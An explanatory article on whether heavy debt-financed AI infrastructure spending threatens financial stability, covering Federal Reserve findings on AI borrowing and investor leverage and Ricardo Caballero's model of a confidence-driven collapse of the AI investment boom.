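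In its more recent *Financial Stability Report*, the Fed considers the banks sound, with capital near record highs, although they still have large paper losses on fixed-rate investments, according to 第一财经. Total business debt has been shrinking relative to GDP. Hyperscalers' strong cash flow also let them borrow less than the telecom companies did for a similar amount of investment, at least until this year.

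The report's findings on borrowing are more worrying. Companies issued more than $680 billion of debt for AI and other advanced computing in 2026 up to October, about five times as much as in all of 2023. This made up about 31 percent of new investment-grade debt from non-financial companies, compared with less than 6 percent in 2023. Lichtenberg reports that the big technology companies' leases, contracts and guarantees have grown even faster than their debt. Hedge funds' leverage is the highest since the data began in 2013, and the largest life insurers' leverage is also high. A fall in AI shares or bonds could therefore force sales by investors who borrowed to buy other assets.

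The Fed also surveys people in finance about threats to financial stability over the next 12 to 18 months. The Chinese news site 澎湃新闻 reports that 87 percent of respondents named AI as an important risk, up from 50 percent in May. Their concerns included high share prices and AI-driven cyberattacks as well as complicated financing, so the figure doesn't measure concern about AI debt alone. Respondents thought cyberattacks and unsustainable government debt would do the most damage.

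On this evidence, a direct repeat of 2008 looks unlikely while most of the debt is long-term and the main tenants are profitable. But the case for calling the risk moderate has weakened over the year. According to the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics (2026), paying from retained earnings used to protect the buildout from trouble in credit markets. The big AI companies have had less of that protection since late 2025. A credit squeeze that starts elsewhere, such as in government bonds, could now stop AI projects even if their customers are still paying.

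### Can lost confidence alone end the boom?

Most accounts of an AI crash begin with bad news, such as disappointing revenue. In a model by Ricardo Caballero, an economist at MIT, a crash can also begin simply because investors stop believing in high AI valuations, even when the growth those valuations produce could justify them.

In the first part of the model, AI stops the returns on capital from falling for a while. Normally each extra machine earns less than the one before, because the number of workers to use it is limited. But AI can do some of the workers' tasks, so building more of it is like adding workers too. Returns start to fall again only when AI has taken over all the tasks it can.

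The second part concerns the return investors demand. As AI replaces labor, more income goes to the owners of capital, who save a larger share of their income than workers do. With more savings to invest, investors eventually accept a lower return.

Together these effects can give the economy two stable outcomes. It can have little capital, no AI and high interest rates, or a lot of capital, widespread AI and low interest rates. The technology is the same in both, and investors' expectations can determine which one the economy moves toward.

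Share prices connect expectations to construction. Caballero uses *Tobin's q*, the market value of capital divided by the cost of replacing it:

**yearly growth of capital = ψ × ln(q) − δ**

Here δ is the share of capital that wears out each year, and ψ measures how strongly investment responds to prices. With illustrative values of ψ = 1 and δ = 10 percent, capital grows by 16 percent a year when q is 1.3. If valuations fall by 23 percent, bringing q down to 1, capital shrinks by 10 percent a year, even though the technology hasn't changed.

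The fall in prices then confirms the pessimists' expectations. Companies build less, so AI takes over fewer tasks and capital owners don't become rich enough to push interest rates down. Without lower interest rates, the old valuations are no longer justified. A small fall in prices may not have this effect, but a large enough one puts the economy on a path back to the low-capital outcome.

Caballero also shows what would make the boom safer or impossible. If AI is productive enough, the bad outcome disappears, and a loss of confidence can't lead the economy there. Government deficits, higher borrowing costs and faster obsolescence work the other way, because they raise the income that each dollar of capital has to earn:

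**required income = (R + δ) × e^(δ/ψ)**

R is the return investors demand. Using the same illustrative values and an R of 5 percent gives:

| | R | δ | Required income per dollar of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5% | 10% | 16.6 cents a year |
| Investors demand one percentage point more | 6% | 10% | 17.7 cents a year |
| Capital becomes obsolete faster | 5% | 15% | 23.2 cents a year |

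If the required income rises too far, the good outcome is no longer possible, and confidence can't restore it. Caballero cites Hyperion's extra percentage point of interest as an example of higher borrowing costs. In this example, though, a plausible change in how long chips last has a much larger effect than Hyperion's extra interest.

Caballero calls the model "a possibility argument" and does not estimate how likely a crash is. The model has no banks or defaults, so it can't show whether a crash would resemble the dot-com crash of 2001 or the financial crisis of 2008. Van Nieuwerburgh's work on leverage fills part of this gap. In the model, a fall in valuations only slows construction, but at a project with 90 percent debt it could also wipe out the owners' equity and leave lenders with losses.

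The autumn's fall in AI shares was evidently too small, or too brief so far, to cut off funding, since investors still paid for Anthropic's new shares and SpaceX's GPUs. It is a poor guide to the effects of a fall two or three times as large, especially on developers who can't wait for prices to recover before they refinance.
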